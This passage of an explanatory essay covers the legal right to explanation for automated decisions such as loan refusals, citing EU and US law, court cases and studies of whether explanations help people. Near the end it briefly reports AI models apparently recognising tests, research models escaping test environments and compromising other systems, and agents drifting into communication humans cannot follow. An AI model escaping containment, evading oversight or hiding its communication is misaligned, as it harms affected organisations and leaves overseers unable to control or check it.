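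An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that the agency had done its duty, although it had told CK nothing more, so she went back to court. An expert appointed by that court listed what the agency should disclose at a minimum: CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. For the toy model, this would mean the three facts on the form, the scoring rule, the applicant's points, and a note that five years or more counts as a long time at one address. The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the agency told her.

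The CJEU confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must set out the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a short and plain form, so that the person can understand which of her data the system used. The court added several points about what this requires:

- A complex formula is not an explanation, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
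- The complexity of a system does not excuse its owner from explaining it.
- A national court may find it enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. (This is a counterfactual explanation.)

So the bank could probably satisfy the GDPR by telling the applicant that it would have approved her without the default, as long as that is true. Sending her all the parameters of a neural network would not satisfy it.

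The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that merely sounds right. The CJEU said that if CK's real assessment differed from the one the agency described to her, the agency had to explain how it had reached the real one. But the court did not say how to test whether an explanation is faithful, and CK could not have tested "equal weighting" herself. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute.

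### What happens to trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that it could refuse to say more in order to protect a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person seeking access and decides how much that person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done. Austrian law normally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

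This arrangement is sensible because data protection authorities have powers that applicants lack. The GDPR lets them demand any information they need and binds their staff to secrecy. An authority could run the bank's model on the applicant's file with and without the default, and confirm the stated reason without showing the formula to a rival. But the process is slow, as CK won her first ruling in October 2019 and the CJEU did not give its answer until February 2025.

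### When a person decides with the help of AI

The GDPR right does not cover a refusal by a loan officer who really considers the file and treats the score as one piece of evidence. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is meant for such cases. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can use it if all of these are true:

- An organisation made a decision about her on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 86 leaves out the systems listed in point 2 of the annex, which deals with critical infrastructure.
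- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already gives her the same right, and no exception applies.

The organisation must then explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. A bank might write: "Our program scored your application at 50, below our usual minimum of 60. A loan officer could have approved it anyway, but decided not to because the default was recent."

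The start date of this right is less clear. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date stayed the same. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the full amended list of starting dates, which gives no separate date for Article 86. Read on its own, Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026.

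But the postponed rules include the ones that determine which systems are high-risk. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 doesn't apply to any system yet. An applicant could reply that the annex already lists credit scoring, and that legislators would have named Article 86 if they had wanted to postpone it. The bank could also point to how the Act treats older systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use when the postponed rules begin, most of the Act applies to it only if someone later makes significant changes to its design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Taken literally, this could permanently exempt an old, unchanged loan program from Article 86. Until a court decides, it is safer for a bank to explain its decision to anyone who asks.

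The amendment also lets public bodies that enforce equality law get documents about a system through the authority that supervises it, which must ask the company for them if necessary. Organisations that use high-risk systems may, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, process data on matters such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. A bank needs such data to compare equally risky applicants from different groups.

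### Specific reasons in American credit law

The American duty is older and applies whether or not a decision is automated. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Debevoise notes that the Act does not require the lender to list every factor or explain how the model combined them.

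Under Regulation B, a lender may not explain a denial by saying only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary adds that the stated reasons must be factors the lender actually scored or, if a person made the decision, facts that person actually reviewed. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

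For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two ways of picking the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The first uses the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off, and the second uses the average for all applicants, so they can produce different reasons.

Suppose a bank applicant has no steady income, a recent move and no default. The toy model starts everyone at 30 points and adds nothing for him, so he scores 30. The people who score exactly 60 have a steady income but have also moved recently, so the first method gives only his income as a reason. If half of all applicants have a long-standing address, his points for address are below the general average, so the second method can also give his address as a reason. A letter listing both reasons would be lawful, but the second could mislead him into staying put for five years and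 applying again. Without a steady income, a long-standing address adds only 10 points, so he would score 40 and the bank would still refuse him.

The commentary also allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or too long. A lender can therefore comply with the American rule without telling the applicant what would have changed the decision, which is the kind of information the CJEU suggested.

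The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in guidance published in 2022 that lenders could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons. In further guidance in 2023, it said that ticking the closest item on its sample form was not enough if that item was not the real reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of these two before relying on them. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, and would remain without the guidance.

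### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

American courts have required less explanation in criminal sentencing. In *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned his high score on COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its formula secret.

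The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from letting a score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing these scores to carry written warnings. One is that the formula is secret, so how the program weighs each factor cannot be disclosed. Another is that some studies have questioned whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

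Checking the inputs would catch a conviction that belonged to somebody else, but not a badly chosen weight. A judge who reads the warnings learns to be careful with the score but not how far to discount it, so two judges could treat the same score quite differently. Neither Loomis nor the sentencing judge knew how COMPAS had weighed the facts. Under the CJEU's approach, the company behind COMPAS would at least have had to show the court, and even a credit card company that refused Loomis credit would have had to tell him which factors counted most against him.

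### Why lawyers want reasons that people can contest

An engineer who explains a refusal usually offers its cause, such as "the default lowered the score by 40 points". A lawyer wants to know what the applicant can say against it, and there are several possibilities:

- *The fact is wrong.* The default belongs to another customer. To argue this, she needs to know the entry and where it came from.
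- *The bank broke its own rule.* The policy says that defaults count for six years, and hers is seven years old. She needs the rule.
- *The bank may not use the fact.* German law, for example, lets a credit agency's score take account of an unpaid debt only under certain conditions. One route requires two written reminders, a warning that the debt might affect her score, and no dispute from her about the debt. (The court that referred the SCHUFA case had serious doubts about whether this German provision fits the GDPR.) She needs to know which debt the score took into account.
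- *Her case deserves an exception.* An illness led to the default. She needs to know that the program ignored it, and who can overrule the program.

"Minus 40" is true in all four cases, and she cannot make any of these arguments from the number alone. She still needs the engineer's answer, because she would waste her appeal by disputing a fact that had not affected the decision.

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, ask what such explanations should be like when courts use AI. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, judges must already give reasons for their judgments and let the parties see the relevant documents, but no court has yet explained what these duties mean for AI. The GDPR right would apply only if a machine replaced the judge, and most AI systems in courts assist judges instead. Article 86 can cover systems that help judges research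 the facts or the law.

Two of their examples show the choice courts face. ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, can predict how a case will end, but it explains only how it works in general. INACIA, a Brazilian system built on a language model, sorts cases by whether they are "grounded in law" and writes specific reasons for each. A litigant could do more with INACIA's reasons, but they are the model's own account of its answer and may not match what led to it.

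Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that the right choice depends on why people should be able to contest decisions. One answer is that their objections correct errors. Another is that a court shows people respect by treating them as rational agents who can answer an argument. On a third view, which they think may protect people best, the right is based on people's relationships with others and with institutions, and is judged by whether it works in practice.

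A plausible but false explanation is hard to defend on any of these views. It leads people to object to the wrong thing, so errors go uncorrected. People also end up answering an argument that nobody relied on. The views differ more on whether greater accuracy can make up for opacity. Someone who cares only about correcting errors might accept an opaque system that makes fewer of them, while someone who cares about respect might not.

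### Which methods can supply the reasons

The earlier methods can all help the bank to meet these duties, but none of them produces a finished legal notice.

| Method | What it can contribute | What the bank still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Directly readable model | The exact rule and how it applied | Put it in plain words and defend the rule if someone challenges it |
| Counterfactual explanation | The kind of information the CJEU suggested | Check that the change is possible, and name the entry it concerns |
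| Attribution (LIME or SHAP) | Candidates for the principal reasons | Run the model again to see whether each one affected the decision |
| Self-explanation by a language model | A draft that people can read | Test the stated reason over repeated runs |
| Tracing inside the network | Possible causes that nobody had named | Confirm them by changing the application |

In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025) argues that the law requires more than after-the-fact explanation methods can provide. He says LIME and Shapley values only approximate a complex model, so they are not reliable enough to reveal or overturn an unfair decision. He would limit fully automated decisions to readable models and would not automate predictions about human behaviour at all, including whether someone will repay a loan.

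He is right that the bank should not copy the top four factors from a SHAP chart into a letter. But his argument, like Rudin's, is weaker against a single counterfactual that the bank has confirmed by rerunning the model. It is stronger when a language model reads a long letter, because the bank can test only the causes it thinks of. The bank might then do better to have an officer decide on stated grounds, without using the model's output. His proposal to stop automating such predictions would also apply to the toy model, so it is about more than explanation.

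### Two letters about the same refusal

Here are two notices the bank could send to the applicant who scored 50.

| | A letter that does not inform her | A letter that does |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "Unfortunately, we cannot offer you a loan at this time." | "We have refused your loan application of 3 March. A computer program made this decision, and no employee reviewed it." |
| Reason | "You did not reach the score that our system requires. It considers many factors, including income, address and repayment history." | "The reason is a past default. Our records show that you failed to repay a loan from Northern Credit in June 2023. Without this entry, we would have approved your application." |
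| Data used | "We obtain data from trusted sources." | "We used three facts: you have a steady income, you have lived at one address for a long time, and you have a past default. The default was reported by the credit agency named below." |
| What she can change | "You may improve your chances by strengthening your financial profile." | "A higher income or a longer time at your address would not have changed this decision." |
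| What she can do now | "Our scoring method is confidential, and we cannot discuss individual results." | "If the default is not yours, or the entry is wrong, tell us and we will check it and score your application again. If there is something the program did not consider, such as an illness, you can ask a loan officer to review the decision. The officer can overrule the program. You can also complain to the data protection authority." |

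The first letter contains no false statements about the score, but it tells her only that she failed. It also suggests that she should earn more, which would not help. Regulation B rules out the reason the letter gives, and the letter also does not meet the standard in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

The second letter reveals little to a rival because it doesn't disclose any points or the formula. An American version would also need a standard statement about the law against credit discrimination and the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender. The bank should keep a record of the run that confirmed the reason, in case she or a regulator asks for proof.

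The letter contains no argument for why one default should outweigh a steady income and many years at one address. If the applicant challenges that weighting, the bank will need evidence about how often people like her repay, and a loan officer with the authority to change the decision.

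## Judging when a decision can be relied on without an explanation

The bank can confirm its reason for refusing the applicant by running the model once more. Other decisions, such as a diagnosis from a scan, are much harder to explain, and an organisation may have to choose between giving up an accurate system and relying on it without an explanation. How much it loses by going without explanations depends on how much they help people. Researchers have measured this by showing explanations to some people and not to others.

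### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

A common argument for explanations is that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that added up weighted facts about each flat. The model used either two facts or eight, and only half of the participants could see its parameters. The researchers picked flats for which both versions almost always predicted the same price, so differences in people's answers came from what they could see.

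People who saw the whole two-fact model were the best at predicting its output, but they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms too high. Seeing the parameters led people to correct this price less, both in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, and in a second, with 750.

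The likely reason is that the parameters drew people's attention away from the flat. The difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note about the odd layout. People who could see the parameters also did better in an experiment where everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model. A bank should therefore flag unusual entries and have its officers judge a file before they see the score.

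Medical training did not solve the problem. In a 2023 trial, Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease from patient descriptions. The Hospitalist reports that 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI models.

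Without AI, the clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right. Biased AI predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with heat maps. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. The heat maps should have warned the clinicians, because according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

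A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), seems more encouraging at first. The reviewers found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that directly measured the effect on decisions, they classed 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative.

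But some of the benefit in the positive studies came from the AI's prediction, not the explanation. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the heat maps prompted were wrong.

Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations make clinicians too ready to accept wrong advice. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one was mixed and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In a separate study in a working emergency department, 45 doctors saw heat maps alongside the AI's predictions and did not change their diagnoses.

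The two improvements came from explanations that made clinicians compare cases or arguments. One explanation showed 16 readers similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that people have to think when they compare alternatives, but can look at a highlighted region passively. This is plausible, but the samples are too small to show whether it is right.

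Some results outside the review are also positive. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a 2025 study of how ordinary people understand radiology reports, explanations led some participants to the right answer even when both they and the AI had been wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but its participants received only correct advice, so explanations that simply made people more likely to follow the advice would also have improved accuracy.

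A useful way to test explanations is to give people false ones. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), researchers shuffled the reasons given for an AI's recommended insulin doses in ten cases without telling the doctors. A bank could do the same with practice files. If officers are just as satisfied with a refusal when the stated reason is wrong, the explanations reassure them without helping them check the decision.

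### Explanations that people avoid

Some people would rather not see an explanation. The blog post *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes a working paper by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which participants acted as loan officers. They decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of who would default, and could choose whether to see an explanation.

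Harvard's D3 Institute reports that some participants in Chan's experiment avoided explanations that might reveal discrimination. How much they avoided them depended on how they were paid. When Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, the difference between the payment schemes almost vanished, so these participants were not simply trying to avoid extra reading.

People also misjudge when an explanation would be useful. In Chan's second experiment, the AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. If a loan officer knew that the applicant had spent those years caring for a parent, the officer could discount the rating if the gap caused it, but not if the applicant's debts did. Knowing about the caregiving therefore makes an explanation more valuable. Yet Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports that participants offered 25.6%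 less for an explanation after receiving such private information. A short tutorial raised their offers by 23.7%.

Even if a bank's loan officers never ask for explanations, the bank therefore can't conclude that they don't need them. An officer who avoids learning that a score depends on race also leaves the applicant exposed to discrimination. Someone with no stake in the loan, such as an auditor, should check what the score depends on.

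### Why an accurate system can still lead to poor decisions

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that choosing the most accurate system is not enough, even if explanations often fail to help. When a person makes the final decision using the system's output, the accuracy of that decision can differ from the accuracy of the system.

Buijsman cites an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, and they did no better than people without the AI. In another study, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 candidates. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, because they put in less effort.

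Telling people how accurate a system is does not help much either. In a third experiment, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

Suppose the bank's program makes the right recommendation for 900 of 1,000 applicants. A loan officer reviews them all, accepts 95% of the right recommendations and overrules 40% of the wrong ones. The final decisions are right for 855 + 40 = 895 applicants, five fewer than with the program alone. If an explanation helped the officer overrule 70% of the wrong recommendations and changed nothing else, the total would be 925. The bank can measure this directly, and should do so before it pays for an explanation tool or assumes that human review makes the system safe.

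Buijsman wants organisations to use AI in roles where a person can still explain the final decision without referring to the AI, which does not require giving up opaque systems. For example, the bank's program could pick out refusals for an officer to reconsider, and the officer would decide each case on grounds they can state.

### The case for judging by results

Doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that it is still uncertain why lithium steadies moods. They relied on evidence that these drugs worked. London argues that where nobody understands the underlying causes well, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one can harm patients through missed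 diagnoses or unnecessary tests.

This argument is strong when the evidence is equally good. But a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while the usual test of a scan-reading network measures only how well it labels stored scans. The recruiters show how much can go wrong between the label and the decision. A drug also keeps the same chemical formula after its trial, whereas a developer can replace a model overnight.

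Other defenders of opaque systems ask for more than a good test score. Durán and Jongsma, whom Buijsman discusses, call a system reliable only if experts also have reason to think that its inputs are relevant. This requires someone to know what information the system uses, but not how the system combines it. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this standard even if it did well on a test, because facial structure is not a sound indicator of crime.

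In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that automated decisions should be judged by their outcomes because the explanations people want may not exist. She gives the example of a mortgage refused because the applicant lacks a long loan history. That fact made a difference to the decision, but the applicant may also want to know why. A long history might be evidence of responsible borrowing, or it might only be correlated with being rich, which would be a less fair basis for refusing her. Taylor doubts that it makes sense to ask an automated system for such a reason, any more than to ask a cloud why it rained. The company that built the system may have had reasons, but it often keeps them secret.

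She also thinks that a full right to explanation would require far more openness than anyone ever demanded of bank managers. She proposes looking at the effects of the decisions instead. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, for instance, that justifies acting against it, even if nobody can find the cause.

Judging a bank's lending decisions by their outcomes works well for regulators, who can compare groups of applicants. It does little for an individual applicant, because she cannot learn from the bank's error rates whether to dispute an entry in her credit report, save more or try another lender. Taylor accepts that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's control over their own lives.

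Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases a right to an explanation would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than other ways of getting what people want from it. They also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in social policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a general right.

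Rare errors can still affect many people. Suppose a bank refuses 20,000 people a year, and one refusal in 200 happens because someone else's default was attributed to the applicant. Those 100 wrong refusals would hardly change the bank's overall error rate, so an audit could miss them. Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that the bank only needs to send every applicant the data it used, which would expose a wrong default without any explanation. That would work well for a form with three facts, but with 200 entries, an applicant could spend weeks correcting entries that made no difference to the decision.

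### What people need in order to speak up for themselves

The best-known defence of the right is Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She starts from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose hero is arrested and eventually executed without learning what he has done or what the rules are. He lacks what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to influence the rules, follow them to reach one's goals, and challenge mistakes.

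Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to an explanation if it protects an important and widespread interest, nothing else protects that interest as well, and the burden of providing it is tolerable. The right applies to institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, whether officials or programs make the decisions. In 2009, for example, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, secret model to evaluate teachers. It contributed to decisions to fire some of them, and those teachers could not find anyone to explain why.

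Vredenburgh also argues that evidence from audits would not be enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised this as possible evidence of discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people do not have a lawyer in the family and would not know from a "red" score that they had grounds for complaint. Vredenburgh concludes that people need to know why an employer or lender considers a fact relevant.

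Her right covers the general rules, the reasons for them, and what people can usually do to satisfy them, but not normally a full account of one decision. She thinks this is often enough, and gives the example of an Australian system that looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight.

Suppose a farm worker earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. The system would average her income and assign her $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she was out of work and properly claimed benefits. Once she knows about the averaging, she can see the mistake without knowing anything else about how the system handled her case.

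The general rule is harder to get from a neural network. Vredenburgh suggests using a simpler model that imitates the network, but Rudin's objection applies again, since the simpler model can be wrong about the person who receives the explanation. Vredenburgh herself says that false explanations are useless or harmful. The bank could meet both concerns by stating its general lending policy and separately confirming the reason for its decision about the applicant.

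Explaining decisions is also expensive. *Can large language models help solve the cost problem* (Munch and Bjerring, 2025) calls this the "cost problem" for the right to an explanation. A language model can write thousands of explanation letters cheaply, but someone still has to check that each one gives the real reason for the decision.

In the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, Cordasco and Véliz argue that to help people defend themselves, an explanation must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it. But in some decisions, nobody can list the criteria in advance, because the decision-maker has to discover what matters. In those cases, they say, reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy, for people as well as for AI. Making explanation letters cheaper to produce would not reduce this conflict.

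A loan officer's best decisions about new businesses may depend on a sense of how the founders handle surprises, which she cannot fully put into words. If the bank insists on reasons that an outsider can check, she will probably turn to measures such as turnover and years of trading, and may miss the most promising firms. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to a detailed explanation. Where people are owed one, the grounds are legality, fairness or trust.

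Their argument is weaker for ordinary loans, where the bank has already decided to predict repayment and has chosen which facts it may use. The argument also depends on the officer's unexplained judgment being better than a checklist. The bank can test this by comparing her successes and failures with the checklist's, and if it has never done so, it has no grounds for excusing her from giving reasons.

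### Whether anyone has considered the person

Vredenburgh's argument is about what the applicant can do with an explanation. Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that the decision-maker owes her proper consideration of her case even if she never asks for an explanation. A bank that doesn't know which facts produced a score can't tell whether it gave those facts the attention they deserved.

One objection is that this argument would also condemn relying on human experts. A judge who accepts a psychiatrist's opinion cannot see how the psychiatrist reached it. A defender of the argument can answer that the judge can ask the psychiatrist which facts mattered and challenge the reply, and that the psychiatrist also had a duty to consider the person. So someone has considered the person even if the judge relies on the psychiatrist's judgment, whereas nobody has if a bank automatically follows an opaque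 score.

The answer is weaker if experts' reports of their own reasons are unreliable, as some of the experiments on self-knowledge suggest. It also leaves out cases where nobody gives the person individual attention and nothing seems wrong. A doctor may rely on a blood test without understanding its chemistry, and nobody considers the patient individually when the laboratory's machine runs the test. But the doctor knows what the test measures and how often it is wrong, and considers the patient when deciding what to do about the result. The duty therefore seems to allow opaque evidence, as long as a person makes the decision and understands what the evidence shows.

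### What testing can and cannot cover

Testing can give strong evidence about how often a system fails on ordinary cases. Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes. If the real error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, n tests without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, she would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

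This reasoning assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the tested ones. It is also a weak guide to unusual cases within that mix. If two scans in every 1,000 show a rare type of tumour, a test on 5,000 scans will include about ten of them. A network that misses all ten but gets every other scan right will score 99.8%.

Some situations never appear in the test. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. Testing for this would have been easy if someone had thought of it in advance. Knowing which features the software uses to recognise a traffic light would help people think of such cases.

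Test data can also contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were at lower risk. They were at lower risk in the records because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, so testing the model on more of the same records would have confirmed the pattern. But using the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers noticed the problem because the model consisted of rules they could read.

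An explanation is most useful for suggesting what to test next. It is less useful for confirming that a system works, because people can find a bad explanation convincing.

Systems that work together are harder to test than any one of them. In June 2026, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his co-author West warned of "interactional opacity". According to TechRadar, they are concerned that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, may come to communicate in ways that drift away from human language and reasoning. The agents' behaviour could become harder for outsiders to interpret even if it remained coherent. Horvitz and West present this as a risk, not as something that has already happened everywhere. They want researchers to study groups of agents and encourage forms of communication that people can follow. The risk is a good reason not to approve a group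 of agents just because each one passed its own test.

### When testing, audit and appeal are enough

An organisation can reasonably do without an explanation of how a system reached its output if it meets all of these conditions:

- *It learns the right answer.* It can find out whether decisions were correct, for refusals as well as approvals, and soon enough to act on mistakes.
- *It tests what it uses.* The test covers the current version, the people who work with it and the kinds of case they will meet, with extra examples of rare ones.
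- *Outsiders can check.* Someone independent can repeat the test and choose new cases.
- *Mistakes can be put right.* The harm is limited or reversible, and a person can get a fresh decision without first having to prove what went wrong.
- *Nobody needs the reason for something else,* such as planning what to do next or finding out whether a decision was lawful.

A loan refusal fails several of them. The bank never learns whether most of the people it refused would have repaid, and the applicant needs to know whether she can do anything to get the loan. An appeal would help, but without a reason she might not realise she has grounds for one. The bank could offer everyone a fresh review by an officer who has not seen the score, but this would cost far more than running the model again without the default. The bank should therefore give the reason. For approvals, testing is usually enough,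 because the bank sees who repays and can correct the model.

A network's reading of a medical scan is easier to rely on without an explanation, because a biopsy or later examination often reveals the right answer. A hospital can also run a trial to see whether patients do better when doctors use the network. The doctor should read the scan before seeing the network's answer, and a second doctor should settle disagreements. The hospital should also send another specialist a random sample of the scans that both the doctor and the network called clear. If the specialist finds nothing in 200 of these scans, the hospital can be fairly confident that fewer than 1.5% of all the scans they both called clear contain something a specialist would catch.

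Under these conditions, the patient needs her doctor to explain the diagnosis and the treatment, but neither of them needs to know how the network combined the pixels. If the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating children, the old test no longer covers how the network is used. The hospital should go back to treating the network's output as a suggestion until it has tested the network again.

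Autonomous agents are the hardest case because they take many steps and can meet situations that nobody tested. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, if the mistakes are independent. Tests may also be misleading if a model suspects it is being tested, as the descriptions of Claude's activations suggested it did.

Independent checking is weak here too. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), Holz notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this, but says that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

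It makes more sense to judge such an agent action by action than to approve it as a whole. Suppose a bank uses one to manage overdue loans:

- *Drafting reminders for staff to send.* Testing and spot checks are enough, because an employee sees each letter and a bad one costs little.
- *Moving a payment date by up to a week.* The bank can allow this if software outside the agent enforces the limit, keeps a record of every change and lets staff reverse it.
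- *Passing a borrower to debt collectors.* An employee should decide this on stated grounds, after checking the facts in the borrower's file. The agent's own account of its reasons is not enough.

If the agent also negotiates with a borrower's agent, the bank should require both to use plain language and keep the messages. The bank should repeat its tests whenever anyone changes the model, the tools it can use or the other systems it deals with.
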